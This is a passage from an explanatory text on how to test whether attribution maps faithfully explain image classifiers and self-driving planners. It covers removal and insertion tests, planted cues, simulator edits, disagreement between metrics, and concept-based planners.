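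In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ROAD to test whether pruning makes maps more faithful. Pruning removes a network's less important weights, usually so that the network can run on a smaller computer. The researchers removed 10 to 20% of the weights from classifiers for American and German traffic signs, either before or after training, and then made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

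On the American signs, nearly all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network when the plain-gradient maps guided the removal. On the German signs, the curves of the pruned and ordinary networks overlapped. The paper still concludes that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability", which the German results do not support.

Even the American results have another possible explanation, because Suwal and colleagues compared maps of different networks, and one network may be more sensitive to missing pixels than another.

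Suppose an ordinary network is 90% accurate after 20% of the pixels are removed in the order a map ranks them, and 92% accurate after the same share is removed at random. For a pruned network, the figures are 70% and 72%. The pruned network's accuracy curve is steeper, but using the map instead of random removal lowers accuracy by 2 points in both networks. A study that compares networks therefore needs a random-removal curve for each one.

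The same problem affects a result for a second type of network, ResNet-18. Without pruning, its accuracy hardly fell as pixels were removed, and the paper takes this as evidence that the network's maps are unfaithful. But the network may have recognised the signs from the filled-in images, in which case accuracy would have hardly fallen even with a perfect map.

### Planting a cue

The tests described so far have no known correct answer to check a map against. An engineer can create one by planting a cue in the training data, as researchers did by placing coloured squares beside handwritten digits and images of clothing.

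In a hypothetical driving example, a researcher adds a yellow sticker to the corner of every training frame in which the driver braked. She trains one planner on these frames and a second on frames with stickers placed at random. She then adds and removes the sticker in test frames. If this changes the first planner's braking but not the second's, only the first relies on the sticker. She needs this check because a network may ignore a planted cue when it has better ones.

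A faithful map should highlight the sticker for the first planner only. Suppose the attribution method highlights it in 90 of 100 frames for the first planner, but also in 60 of 100 for the second. Then the method evidently tends to mark bright yellow objects whether or not the planner uses them.

Passing this test shows that the attribution method can expose a shortcut that, like the sticker, is small, bright and always in the same place. A real shortcut may instead be the evening light, which covers the whole image, or the car's past speed, which isn't in the image at all. The planner with the sticker is also different from the one that will be released, so the result is evidence about the method but doesn't show whether any particular map of the released planner is right.

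### Editing the scene

A driving simulator can render the same junction with a green light, without the car ahead, or with both changes. It draws the road behind the missing car and removes the car's shadow, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a fill value for the removed pixels. Re-rendering the scene is therefore the most direct of the tests, though it usually takes the most work.

In an open-loop test, the tester gives the planner the original frame and each edited version, keeps the past motion and route instruction fixed, and measures how far the planned path moves. Suppose the path moves 0.2 metres when the light is changed to green, 6 metres when the car ahead is removed, and 9 metres with both changes. The planner relied mostly on the car, so a map that ranks the traffic light first is wrong about this frame. The combined edit covers cases where either cue alone would be enough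 to produce the original path.

If the effects of the edits match the map's ranking, the planner depends on the highlighted objects in a scene it could plausibly encounter. But a planner trained on real recordings may react to the rendering itself rather than to the edit. Keeping the car's past motion fixed can also hide a dependence, since the planner may keep braking only because the recorded car was already slowing down.

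In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car, so each decision affects what the cameras record next. The engineer starts the drive a few seconds before the junction and sees whether the car stops. This can reveal faults that tests on recorded frames miss, as with the imitation-learning models that predicted recorded driving well but drove badly.

It is harder to judge a single map from a closed-loop result. After a second, the car in the edited scene is in a different place and receives different images, so no single frame's map can explain the whole difference in driving. A shift of 0.2 metres at the start may determine whether the car fits into a gap in traffic later. An emergency-braking system may also stop the car when the planner would not have, which hides the planner's error. To separate these effects, the engineer can run the open-loop test at several moments of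 the same drive and repeat the drive from slightly different starting positions.

### Why the tests disagree

Deletion and insertion can give different results even when unfamiliar images cause no problems. For example, an image might have four equal parts: a red light, a braking car, a building and the sky. One model brakes if it detects either the light or the car, while another brakes only if it detects both.

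| Model | Order in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | Light, car, building, sky | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Either cue is enough | Light, building, sky, car | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both cues are needed | Light, car, building, sky | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Both cues are needed | Light, building, sky, car | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The map that ranks the car last is clearly worse for both models. When either cue is enough to make the model brake, only the deletion test reveals the mistake, because in the insertion test the light alone restores full braking. When the model needs both cues, only the insertion test reveals it, because in the deletion test hiding the light stops the braking at once.

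Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model for which three tests each choose a different map. Its output is 20 with all four features present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. One of the tests, called infidelity, checks whether the attributions predict such changes:

infidelity = E[(Σ *a*ᵢ*I*ᵢ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²],

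where *I* is a change to the input and the average runs over many such changes. In this example, each change removes one feature. The other two tests use only the two features that a map ranks highest.

| Attributions in the map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
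| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The map in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature individually, but its two highest-ranked features alone produce an output of only 1. The three tests give different results because they measure different relations between the map and the model, not because of a calculation error.

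Shanklin and colleagues argue that asking for an accurate explanation does not specify what the explanation should state about the model. A highlighted region could mean that the output depends on it, that the region is enough to produce the output, or that changing it would alter the output by a certain amount. The right test depends on which of these the user needs. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, but the argument also applies to driving. The accident investigator asking about the red light needs a removal test, whereas a safety assessor may need to know whether the light alone is enough to stop the car.

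Some disagreements between tests come from errors in measurement, which Shanklin and colleagues separate from choices about which statement to check. If a grey patch changes braking because the model mistakes it for a lorry, the experiment is faulty whichever statement the engineer wanted to check. She also shouldn't choose the test after seeing the results, since one of several tests will often favour the method she prefers.

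Large tests on photographs show how far the rankings can diverge. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared attribution methods on 3,000 images per classifier. These are some of their results for the network ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation of the insertion score | 0.849 | 0.207 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
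| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

The four methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tests. Integrated gradients probably gets its result because it tends to mark scattered pixels. Removing these pixels quickly spoils an object's details, but the pixels alone show too little for the network to recognise the object.

Zhang and McMillan deliberately designed the method in the top row to exploit the insertion test. They adjusted its masks until the insertion score was as high as possible, to find out what produces a high score. They then ran the optimisation with an all-black image instead of a photograph. It still made six networks give the requested answer in 92.8 to 100% of cases, so masking could itself create patterns that the networks recognised.

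They call the underlying problem *pathway rerouting*: a masked image leads to the original answer, but through internal features that had little to do with that answer in the full image. To detect it, they switched off channels that supported the original prediction, one by one, until the network's confidence had halved. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

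*ρ* = insertion score with the channels off / ordinary insertion score.

If a map's score depends on the same channels as the original prediction, *ρ* should be low. It was between 0.36 and 0.46 for most ordinary methods. For the optimised maps, it was 0.79 and 0.82 on the two networks, so about four fifths of the score remained without the channels that mattered most to the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the score for any method, which shows that the selected channels were important.

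Zhang and McMillan also built a version that blocks changes leading away from the network's original activations. On ResNet-50, this version still had a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM (0.590). Its *ρ* was 0.42, and the black-image trick worked in only 0.1% of cases.

The researchers conclude that the features a faithful map highlights must control the output through the same computation that produced the original prediction. Someone who only wants to know how the output responds to changes in the scene may not need this stricter standard. The standard is also hard to apply, because masking always changes a network's internal state, and no value of *ρ* marks the point at which a map becomes unfaithful. The researchers say that their measures can rank methods but can't certify them as faithful.

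All of these experiments used image classifiers, but planners could have the same problem, because the search by Yang and colleagues also looks for regions that reproduce the planner's output. Its regions are much coarser than single pixels, and it also favours regions whose removal changes the output, which leaves less room for masking artifacts. Repeating the search on six blank camera images would still be a sensible check.

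A faithfulness score means little without a description of the test, because the test involves so many choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A paper that reports a faithfulness score should likewise state the fill value, the size of the regions, the output measured and the score for a random ordering of the regions.

### Planners that decide through named concepts

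Developers can build explanations into the planner instead of adding a map afterwards. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system from researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional that explains a vehicle's behaviour through concepts people easily understand. The explanations helped drivers predict what the vehicle would do in surprising situations, which is better evidence that they are useful than a high rating.

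In the general form of this idea, the network first computes a score for each named concept, such as "red light ahead" or "blocked lane", and then calculates its decision from those scores alone:

*y* = *g*(*c*₁(*x*), …, *c*ₘ(*x*)),

where *c*ₖ(*x*) is the score for concept *k* and *g* is the part of the network that makes the decision. An engineer can set "red light ahead" to zero, run *g* again and find out exactly how much the decision depended on that score. She doesn't have to mask the image, so grey patches and blurred lamps can't distort the result.

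A concept's score may not measure what its name suggests. If most junctions in the training data had red lights, the score for "red light ahead" may respond to the junction itself. An engineer could then prove that the car braked because of this score, but wrongly conclude that it braked for the red light. To check, she has to turn the light green in the scene and see whether the score falls, which is the same kind of experiment that a saliency map needs.

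The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. For example, the exact value of "blocked lane" might vary with the car's speed, and the planner could learn to use that variation. If other signals can reach the decision without passing through the concepts, changing the scores reveals only part of what the planner relies on. The list of concepts may also lack the real cause, in which case the closest available concept will appear in the explanation instead.

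Drivers' correct predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful to the planner. A driver who reads "red light ahead" will correctly expect the car to brake at most junctions, even if the score responds to the junction rather than the light. The prediction fails only where a junction and a red light don't occur together, such as at a junction with a green light, so a test of such a planner needs to include those scenes.
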